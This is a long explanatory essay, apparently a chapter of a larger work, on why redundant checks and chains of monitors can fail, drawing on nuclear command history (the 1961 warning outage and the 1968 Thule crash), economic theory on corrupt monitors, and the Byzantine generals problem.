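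A commander could protect time for review by requiring a second analyst to read the original evidence before any operation began. A president who followed a similar rule after a missile warning would give up the option of firing the silo missiles before they are hit. Faster analysis could allow more time for review while preserving that option. If software cut the assessment of an attack from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to question it, as long as planners did not use the saved time to demand a faster launch.

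## Why can another check make a system less safe?

A second analyst who rereads the original evidence is a form of redundancy, like the second key in a launch centre. The argument for adding such checks is that the miss rates of independent checks multiply, so if three of them each miss 1 per cent of errors, only one error in a million gets past all three.

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann introduced engineers to the idea of feeding the same data to several identical, unreliable machines and accepting the majority's answer. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that multiplying failure rates also lets manufacturers claim a reliability they could never test. American regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. No laboratory can run a test that long, but a manufacturer can test a part and its backup separately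 and multiply the two rates. The result is correct only if the parts fail independently.

### A shared cause sets a floor

Suppose each check misses 1 per cent of errors, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that defeats every check at once. Each check then misses 0.1 per cent of errors for the shared reason and 0.9 per cent for reasons of its own. Two checks together miss 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or about 0.11 per cent.

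| Number of checks | Errors missed if the checks are independent | Errors missed if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

The second check is still worth having because it removes almost nine-tenths of the misses. The third adds almost nothing, and no number of further checks can bring the miss rate below 0.1 per cent. Halving the shared part would help more, since two checks would then miss only about 0.06 per cent.

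In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 received a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

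One remedy is to have different people design each part, though the parts can still fail together. In N-version programming, several programmers work separately from the same specification, and a voting device accepts the answer that most programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. Each version was extremely reliable, but Knight and Leveson found that several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

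A few shared errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose three programs vote, and each gives a wrong answer on 100 inputs in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about one input in 33 million. If two of the programs share ten of their 100 errors, the majority will be wrong on ten inputs in a million, more than 300 times as often. On those inputs, the two programs will outvote the third even when it is right. Adding two programs with the same fault to one correct program would therefore make the system worse.

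Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem their programmers had solved, but supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Downer reads the wider evidence as showing that different designs are safer than identical ones, but not as safe as they would be if their failures were independent. Designers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways and to find the same conditions unusual. The multiple algorithms Lowther and McGiffin propose would have the same weakness. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, though AI models can share errors too.

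### When the extra part does the damage

Another check can be useless if the same cause makes it and the existing checks fail, but it does harm only if it adds a danger or changes how people behave. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes three ways this can happen. Sagan wrote it after the attacks of September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites.

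One reason is that an extra part can fail in a way that makes the other parts fail too. Aircraft engines are the standard example. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The table shows the risk for different numbers of engines.

| Engines | All stop without an explosion | At least one explodes | Total risk of losing the aircraft |
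|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.81% | 1.99% | 2.80% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 2.97% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.94% | 3.95% |

Two engines make a plane much safer than one, but a third adds more risk from a possible explosion than it removes by serving as a backup. Boeing made a similar calculation, with realistic figures, when it gave its 777 two engines. Similarly, each new guard can help watch for attackers but might also be an insider who helps them.

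Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasized such pitfalls. He distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures in several parts that share an outside cause. The distinction matters because a strong casing can keep an exploding engine from damaging other parts, but it can't protect several engines from volcanic ash.

### When people rely on the other checks

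Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the error. Unlike mechanical backups, guards and inspectors can shirk because they know that others are checking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Donald Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake.

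A hundred reviewers can do worse than one only if they relax a great deal or all overlook the same thing. If one reviewer working alone would catch the error nine times in ten, a hundred independent reviewers would do worse only if each caught it less than about 2.3 per cent of the time. But if everyone skipped the switches because they assumed an earlier reviewer had tested them, this shirking would give all hundred reviews a common cause of failure.

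The third mechanism is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of child-proof caps on aspirin bottles. Child poisonings increased because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Sagan explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 in the same way. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but the cold before the launch had stiffened both. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

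The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA had gradually come to accept known faults as normal and that its managers followed the rules. Sagan replies that this does not explain why the managers failed to ask for more time. One manager later said that they had counted on the second ring to seal, which supports Sagan's explanation, but both explanations could be true.

Norman adds a fourth mechanism, in which conscientious workers bypass a safeguard because it stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. Norman thinks more training won't fix this because the best-motivated people do it too. The missile crews who left a blast door open while an officer slept may be an example, though laziness would explain this equally well.

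### How many guards are too many?

These mechanisms show that extra guards could reduce security, but not that they usually do. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted Sagan's warning but tested how much the result depended on Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. The table applies the three rules, assuming that guards fail independently.

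| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's rule the best number of guards is two, and six are worthless. Bunn thinks the multiplied versions are more plausible, because many sites employ far more than six guards and their managers evidently do not expect all the guards to give up. But neither he nor Sagan had data on the real shape of the curve.

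More guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if there were enough of them to win. A larger force can also spare people for a two-person rule and survive a traitor more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but a force of 20 would still greatly outnumber the attackers.

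Adding guards in a hurry can make a nuclear plant less safe. Bunn cites evidence that after 2001 some plants made tired guards work longer hours and relaxed their background checks. He proposed collecting data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already staged with laser-tag-style weapons. These tests would probably understate how much guards neglect their duties, because guards know when they are being tested.

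Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated managers who hire guards whenever security seems too low. When the model included no other effects, hiring solved the problem. But when some guards could be infiltrators and managers could properly supervise only ten guards, security rose for a while and then fell. Shirking by itself was wasteful but did not make hiring backfire in the long run, since about 17 guards who relied on one another would do the work of ten diligent ones in the model. Greater risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself either, but it kept security so close to the minimum that infiltrators could easily push it below.

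The simulation supports Sagan's point about insiders only under certain assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that infiltration becomes 20 times as likely once the force is a fifth larger than managers can supervise, and this assumption causes much of the decline in security. The model also assumes that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55 per cent, which rules out the collapse in Sagan's version. Security held up better when supervision grew along with the force, so the number of guards may matter less than whether managers can supervise them.

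### 1961: separate lines through one relay station

The American warning system offers real examples of both a hidden common cause and a check with dangers of its own. At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, lights at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha showed a fault with the radars that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. The radar stations were at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs to find out what was wrong, but those lines were dead too.

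An attacker might well begin by destroying the radars, and missiles could arrive within fifteen minutes of crossing the Arctic. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered all the bombers on alert to the runways. He did not alert the president because he suspected a signal failure, according to the press report that Goldstein and Miller reproduce in *Accidental War*. The lines came back after just over four minutes. The bombers continued to the runways as a precaution, and half the force was ready to take off twelve and a half minutes after Power's order.

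The radars' own lines had looked well protected. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official Air Force study, describes two routes from Thule. One ran by undersea cable to Newfoundland, then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island, then continued through Labrador, and had become fully operational only ten weeks before the outage. Both ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the results to Omaha, so the duplicate lines could not help Omaha if it lost its connection to Colorado.

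That connection was also supposed to have backups. The journalist Richard Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes the failure to a single switch in Colorado. It adds that the telephone company AT&T had assured the government it was providing separate circuits. According to NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, a motor had overheated at the relay station that all the lines shared.

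The fault looked more like an attack because people believed the backups were independent. Suppose each of two lines fails one day in 1,000, an attack happens one day in 100,000, and an attack would cut both lines. An officer who thinks the lines are independent expects both to fail by chance only one day in a million. If both go dead, he would put the chance of an attack at about 91 per cent. If he knows that both lines run through one switch that fails one day in 1,000, he would put it at only about 1 per cent. AT&T's false assurance left the lines unprotected and also misled the people who had to work out why they had gone dead.

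### The bomber that watched the radar

Strategic Air Command had already prepared for losing contact with the radar. In August 1961, according to Today I Found Out's *Fire, Ice, and Plutonium*, it began keeping a B-52 bomber in the air near Thule. If the radar stopped reporting, headquarters could ask the crew by radio whether the base was still there. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits this aircraft with ending the November alert. Fryklund does not mention the aircraft, but the flights were secret when he wrote.

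The observing aircraft was also a bomber on airborne alert, carrying hydrogen bombs. On 21 January 1968, six hours into a patrol, smoke filled the cockpit and fire destroyed the electrical systems. The crew tried to reach Thule, but the aircraft hit the ice seven miles west of the base, according to Military.com's account of the crash (2026).

The bomber was there to help explain why the radar station had gone silent if it ever did, but it could have caused that silence by crashing into the station. The bomber would then not have answered when headquarters called to ask what had happened. Headquarters would have had two supposedly separate signs that Thule was gone. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), Forden takes this case from Sagan's earlier book and warns that the United States might have responded to what it assumed was a nuclear attack. The bombs' safety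 devices prevented a nuclear explosion, which would have made the false evidence even more convincing.

Secrecy would have made the mistake harder to correct. The National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* confirms that the bomber was secretly monitoring the radar. MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*, a popular history by a company that sells jet flights, reports that Strategic Air Command hid the assignment from civilian officials after the defence secretary tried to cut the alert flights in 1966. If so, officials in Washington would not have known that an American aircraft could explain the silence.

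The extra check had some value, since it reportedly resolved the 1961 alarm, but the crew could see whether a radar was standing without carrying hydrogen bombs. The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command removed nuclear weapons from its airborne alert flights. According to *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, an aircraft was still monitoring Thule in 1969, without nuclear weapons and on a route outside Greenland's airspace. These changes kept most of the check's benefit and removed its worst danger.

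### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. He thought redundancy can make such systems less safe, because every backup is another part that can interact with the rest. According to the Council for a Livable World, the political scientist Paul Bracken also described nuclear warning as a tightly coupled system, in which a small disturbance can grow.

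Researchers who study high-reliability organizations think good management can prevent such accidents. Their examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few disasters. They regard redundancy as one of the main reasons. Downer describes navigation teams on US Navy ships, whose members share knowledge and have light enough workloads to notice one another's mistakes. On this view, shirking is an organizational failure that training and a strong sense of duty can overcome.

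In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared the two views with the American nuclear record and concluded that Perrow's fitted it better. He found that safety devices and backup systems had produced dangerous false warnings, as NORAD's line-check messages did in 1980. He also thought that individual common sense had prevented disasters that the system's design had not.

One of the incidents happened on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them. Other radars should have been able to check the report, but they were not operating. The office that normally warned the operators about satellites had other work because of the crisis. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded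 at the predicted time.

Defenders of the system can cite the same record as evidence that extra checks make it safer. Pentagon officials told Fryklund in 1962 that the outage had shown the safeguards working, because several more checks remained before planes on the runway could have started a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants missiles taken off high alert, concedes that in most incidents only one or two things went wrong, and that a disaster would have required more.

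A near miss is weak evidence about a system's safety unless we know what prevented the accident. In 1961, it was largely planned safeguards, which let Power move the bombers without committing them to an attack. In 1968, the radar survived by chance, because a burning aircraft happened to come down elsewhere. Escapes that depended on chance support Sagan's judgement that the organization was less safe than its record suggested, but they do not show that an accidental nuclear war is inevitable.

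Perrow's idea of coupling also explains why the same fault could be more dangerous today. Even if Power had sent the bombers off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and leaders would have had at least two hours to investigate before giving that order. A president deciding whether to launch silo missiles on warning has only minutes to find out that two dead lines run through the same switch.

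## Must the chain of monitors go on forever?

A depot owner can hire an inspector to watch his night guard and a second inspector to watch the first, but he has to stop somewhere. Nobody watches the last inspector, so the owner needs some other reason to rely on him.

### Juvenal, Plato and Hurwicz

The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in the second century. In his sixth satire, friends advise locking up a wife to keep her faithful, and the speaker asks who will guard the guards. He continues, in the translation printed in Cherwell's *Beyond Juvenal* (2018), "The wife plans ahead and begins with them." The guards fail because the wife wins them over, which economists would now call collusion.

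Plato had taken the opposite view some five hundred years earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) contrasted the two views. He conceded that an endless chain would make enforcement impossible, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But people do enforce many rules, so he looked for ways the chain could end.

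Some rules need no guard. Spikes at a car park's exit slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way, whether or not an attendant is watching. Other rules depend on people whose ethics prevent them from acting corruptly. Hurwicz called these people "intervenors", and Glaucon, in effect, assumed that every guardian was one. Hurwicz thought that they existed but were rare, and that well-run societies try to make them judges and rulers.

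Hurwicz also described ways to end the chain that don't depend on such ethics. If officials take bribes and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, and they have reason to because the law is meant to protect voters. Officials may also enforce the law out of ambition. In one case he described, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. The arrests advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame.

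Finally, the chain can form a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Hurwicz said that this works if watching people makes them truthful, which is itself in doubt.

### Can guards watch one another?

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, worked out when the members of a circle will keep auditing each other. In their model, each member can audit a neighbour, at some cost, to see whether that neighbour carried out his own last audit. The evidence is imperfect, and a neighbour who gets a bad result receives a fixed punishment. After each round, there is some probability of another.

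Suppose an audit takes 10 units of effort, the punishment is as bad as 100 units of effort, and skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad result by 50 percentage points. A member who skips saves 10 units but expects to lose 50 if another round follows. Auditing is worth the effort if the chance of another round is at least one in five. If the chance is exactly one in five, four rounds in five would be the last, so the chain would usually be short.

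The chain need not go on forever, as long as nobody can know in advance which round is the last. If everyone knew that the fifth round was the last, nobody would bother to audit in it. Nobody would then have a reason to audit in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The punishment in this model never has to grow, but the model leaves out Juvenal's problem. A member can only do an audit or skip it, so he can't take a bribe to keep quiet or invent a bad result. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, makes the same objection to Hurwicz's circle, which omits corruption between the guards.

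A group may be able to limit such deals by judging its members together. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2019) argues that rulers have always kept courts and councils partly for this reason. If all the high officials hear the case against one of them, a leader who punishes him unjustly loses the trust of the rest. The group has to be small enough to meet and hear the evidence.

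### Planting a violation

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) proposes testing the monitor with violations the employer already knows about. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a shortage, he can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting a clean till has the same flaw. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count.

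In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on the others only if he reports none. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

If Ann takes money only one night in 100, Bob could report a clean till every time and nearly always be right, so she has to pay him more for correctly reporting a shortage. Under the formula in another of Rahman's examples, she would pay 100 units for that and about 1.01 for correctly reporting a clean till. Bob would then earn an average of one unit a night if he always gave the same answer, whichever it was, and two if he counted the money. The top reward has to grow without limit as the tests become rarer.

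Many organisations already run such tests, though usually with simpler rewards. American airport security projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the border patrol. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see who handed them in.

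The test can fail if somebody tells the monitor about it. In Rahman's other example, an employer occasionally tells a worker called Friday to be idle, and pays a monitor called Robinson only if his report matches Friday's secret instructions. If Friday tells Robinson the instructions, Robinson can collect his pay without watching him. Rahman acknowledges this "overt failure to be collusion-proof", but points out that the two might still choose not to talk, and that adding a second worker would allow a contract that resists collusion.

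Strulovici adds that the method suits repeated tasks in which a fake violation does little harm, and that the employer must keep her promises. Ann could cheat Bob by denying that she had taken the money. The chain of monitors now ends with her, and nothing in the scheme keeps her honest.

### What happens if every monitor takes bribes?

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analysed a chain in which nobody is honest for honesty's sake. It begins with a suspect who may have committed a crime. Each round then works as follows:

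1. A new monitor decides whether to investigate the previous person in the chain, at a cost, or to shirk. If that person did wrong, an investigation finds proof with a fixed probability.
2. A monitor who finds proof can offer to hide it in exchange for a bribe.
3. Otherwise the monitor either accuses the previous person or reports finding nothing. He can make an accusation without any proof.
4. An accusation earns the monitor a reward and costs the accused a fine. It also brings in the next monitor, who may investigate whether the accusation had proof behind it. A report of finding nothing ends the process.

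The theorem concerns *collusion-free equilibria*. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. An equilibrium is collusion-free if the rewards are high enough that no monitor and culprit would both gain by hiding a discovery. If detection is imperfect and rewards have an upper limit, no monitor in a collusion-free equilibrium ever investigates and truthfully reports what he finds.

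Lower rewards would not help. Monitors would then sell every genuine discovery, so every public accusation would be a lie.

The theorem assumes that monitors care only about their own payoffs and that they value a gamble at its average payoff. It also assumes that a monitor and the person he investigates agree on a bribe whenever both would gain from it.

The proof rests on two temptations that together force rewards upward. Call the reward for an accusation in round *n* Rₙ, and the fine for someone whose accusation the next monitor declares false Pₙ. A monitor who can prove that the last accusation was false could sell his silence for as much as the fine, so exposing the lie must pay at least that much:

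Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Pₙ

The other temptation is to accuse without proof. A false accuser collects his reward for certain but pays the fine only if the next monitor accuses him in turn. If that happens with probability *q*, deterring him requires q × Pₙ ≥ Rₙ. Putting the two conditions together gives:

Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Rₙ / q

Since *q* is less than one, each reward must exceed the one before. The increases cannot shrink away to nothing, because a monitor will pay for an honest investigation only if he runs a real risk of an honest investigation himself. With an investigation cost *c* and a reward ceiling R̄, the next monitor must investigate honestly with probability at least c/R̄. An honest investigation misses a lie with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the probability of detection. A liar therefore escapes with probability at least (1 − λ)c/R̄, and rewards must grow in each round by at least the factor:

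G = 1 / (1 − (1 − λ)c/R̄)

With a cost of 1, a ceiling of 10 and detection of 0.9, the factor is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward that starts at 1 passes the ceiling after about 230 rounds. Other values change the number of rounds but not the conclusion, unless detection is perfect:

| Detection probability | Reward ceiling | Minimum growth per round | Rounds until a reward of 1 passes the ceiling |
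|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.3% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1 | 10 | none | never |

If nobody will investigate honestly in some late round, the monitor just before it can lie without fear of being caught, so he has no reason to investigate either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier monitor, so monitoring fails from the first round rather than working for 229 rounds and then stopping.

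Few people would reason backwards through 230 rounds, and the last round would come only after an unbroken series of accusations. The theorem is therefore a poor predictor of what real inspectors do. It better supports the narrower conclusion that, under these assumptions, no finite budget for rewards and fines can replace honesty.

### How far does the theorem reach?

In the main model, a monitor who reports nothing is safe from investigation, because the process ends there. But the owner worries most about the inspector who signs the depot's log at home, and he reports nothing too. Strulovici sketches a version in which the next monitor can also investigate a silent one. The proof for that version requires that the probability of catching a false accuser and the probability of catching someone who shirked or hid evidence add up to less than one. If detection is better than that, for example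 if both probabilities are 0.9, the impossibility no longer follows.

*Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (Strulovici, 2016), an earlier summary of the theory, gives a different reason why silence is hard to police. Each honest investigation that finds nothing makes guilt less likely, so the next one is less worthwhile. Suppose an official has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, and an investigation costs 1, detects corruption nine times in ten and earns 10 if it does. The first investigator can expect to earn 1.8, which is more than the cost, so he investigates. After an honest report of nothing, the chance of corruption falls to 2.4 per cent. A second investigator could expect to earn only 0.22, so he doesn't investigate, and the first can safely sell a clean report. Rahman's planted violations would help by keeping up the chance that there is something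 to find.

The assumption about bribes is also stronger than it looks, because it requires the culprit to know how large a bribe the monitor will accept. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that an employer can sometimes gain by varying the monitor's reward at random and telling only the monitor what it is. Suppose the fine is 10 and everyone knows that the monitor earns 5 for exposing the culprit. A bribe of just over 5 then always works. If the reward is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the culprit's best offer is still 5, but the monitor accepts it only half the time. The culprit's expected loss rises from 5 to 7.5, although the average reward is the same.

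A monitor's honesty makes the largest difference. Strulovici points out that one later monitor whom everybody trusts to find and report the truth can deter misconduct by all the earlier ones, because his report will expose it. Even a small chance that he is honest can be enough if the rewards and punishments are correspondingly large. But the others must believe that chance exists. If they wrongly think an honest monitor is corrupt, nobody can use his findings to reward or punish anyone, and the chain can fail as if he were corrupt.

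The same 2020 paper shows that a chain of selfish investigators can break down even without bribes if the evidence runs out. For example, a sports authority might send an athlete's two blood samples to two laboratories in turn. The second laboratory uses up the last sample, so nobody can contradict its report and it has no reason to do the test properly. The first laboratory then can't expect its result to be checked against a truthful one, so it has no reason to test properly either. A larger fixed supply of samples doesn't help, because the investigators can foresee that it may run low.

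Evidence that anyone can recheck, such as a mathematical proof or a repeatable experiment, avoids this problem. An employer can reward investigators when later findings support their reports and punish them otherwise. This is another way to stop the regress, because no particular investigator has to be the last.

None of this applies to broken equipment, such as a faulty radar, because equipment cannot be bribed. The theorem also has little bearing on officers who would report a colleague out of duty. Computer science has a more hopeful result for groups whose members are mostly reliable.

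### Four generals can manage what three cannot

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is about how a computer system can keep working when a faulty part sends conflicting information to other parts. The US Army's Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command was one of the paper's sponsors, and its examples include a missile defence system with several radars and computing sites.

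"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

With three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor can make this impossible. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant says he was told to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander's order, or a treacherous commander sent them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell who the traitor is. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant is loyal and was ordered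 to retreat, so he must retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

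The result has assumptions of its own:

- Every message arrives unaltered.
- The receiver knows who sent it.
- The receiver can tell if an expected message is missing, which in practice requires time limits and synchronised clocks.
- Each general can send messages directly to all the others.
- Loyal generals follow the procedure exactly.

If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, three are enough to cope with one traitor. The lieutenants can then catch a commander who sends contradictory orders by showing each other his signature on both. With or without signatures, protecting against more traitors takes time and many messages. Ten generals can withstand three traitors without signatures, but may need four rounds and 3,024 messages.

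This result is compatible with Strulovici's because the two rest on different assumptions. Lamport and colleagues let the traitors do anything, including plot together, but assume that there are only a few and that everyone else stays loyal even against their own interests. Strulovici assumes that nobody is loyal. A finite group can therefore check itself without an endless chain of monitors if enough of its members are sound, but the mathematics does not cover what makes them sound. A bribe offered to everyone, or a fault in software they all use, could affect more than a third of them at once.

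Monitors can also agree on something false. In June 1980, NORAD's faulty multiplexer sent different reports to different command posts, like a treacherous commander in the Byzantine generals problem. A solution to that problem would have made all the posts accept the same number, but the number could still have been false.

### What would each way out look like in a nuclear force?

| Way to stop the chain | A nuclear version | What could still defeat it |
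|---|---|---|
| Physical device | A warhead part that melts before the safety switches fail | A mistake or sabotage when people design or build it |
| Honest people | Officers who would refuse a bribe or report a friend | Honest error, or a belief among others that they are corrupt |
| Voters | Elections after public inquiries into accidents and false alarms | Secrecy, and the speed of a launch |
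| Self-interested exposure | An investigator who wins promotion by uncovering a cover-up | Retaliation against the people who talk |
| Circle of guards | Missile crews that inspect one another's launch centres | A deal between neighbours |
| Planted violations | A mock intruder at a weapons store | A warning to the guards, or a test that others take for a real attack |
| Repeatable evidence | Stored sensor data that several teams can analyse again | A false or incomplete recording |
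| Agreement among separate parties | Four command posts that exchange their readings before they act | A fault or motive that several of them share |

A bribe in a missile force can be a favor rather than money. For example, two officers who agree not to report each other's naps both gain, and each has something to lose if the other talks. Separating the crews and changing the pairs often would make such agreements harder to keep, because an officer would not know what his next partner would tolerate.

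Exposure depends on people willing to speak. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2012), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, point out that a culprit can threaten likely informants. An authority that acts on every tip gives people more reason to behave well, but it also makes it easier for the culprit to work out who talked, which would be obvious at once in a launch crew of two.

Planted violations are safest at the gate of a weapons store, where the people in charge can stop the exercise. A planted missile warning is far more dangerous. In November 1979, fighters took off in response to a simulated attack. To test whether officers would question a false alarm, a planner would have to deceive them without also deceiving the commanders who could order forces to move. If officers came to expect such tests, they might mistake a real attack for a test.

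Voters, investigators, planted tests and repeated analysis can influence who is on duty and how carefully they work, but none can stop a mistaken launch order within ten minutes. In that time, a force can rely only on its devices, the honesty and judgement of the people present, and what those people can learn from one another.

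## How can anyone show that a check works when it is almost never needed?

Nobody can judge a missile-warning system by how well it detects real nuclear missile attacks, because there has never been one. The same is true of most devices that a nuclear force would rely on in the last ten minutes. Engineers therefore test such checks in advance. Where testing is not enough, they use mathematical proof or a written argument that other people can challenge.

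### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose engineers want to show that a device fails less than once in a billion hours, the standard that American regulators apply to critical aircraft parts. They switch it on, and it never fails. To be 99 per cent confident that it meets the standard, they must run it until a device that just missed the standard would have had only a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long.

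If a device fails at a steady average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 1 per cent gives:

e^(−λt) = 0.01

t = ln(100) / λ = 4.605 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

Testing one device would take about 525,000 years. If the engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, the test would still take more than 52 years, and a single failure would make it longer.

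Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to computer programs, including those that might arm nuclear warheads. Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start and cause failures only when particular inputs arrive. The formula still applies because those inputs arrive unpredictably.

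Running several programs side by side does not avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their errors were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Engineers might then wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

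Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again before it fails. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a forecast of about a thousand more.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

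A check that people seldom use is easier to test in one respect. What matters is how often it fails when needed, so engineers can count trials instead of hours:

| Chance of failure to rule out | Trials without a failure needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million |

A machine could try 4.6 million codes on an electronic lock in a few days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs and allows fast trials. Writing from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

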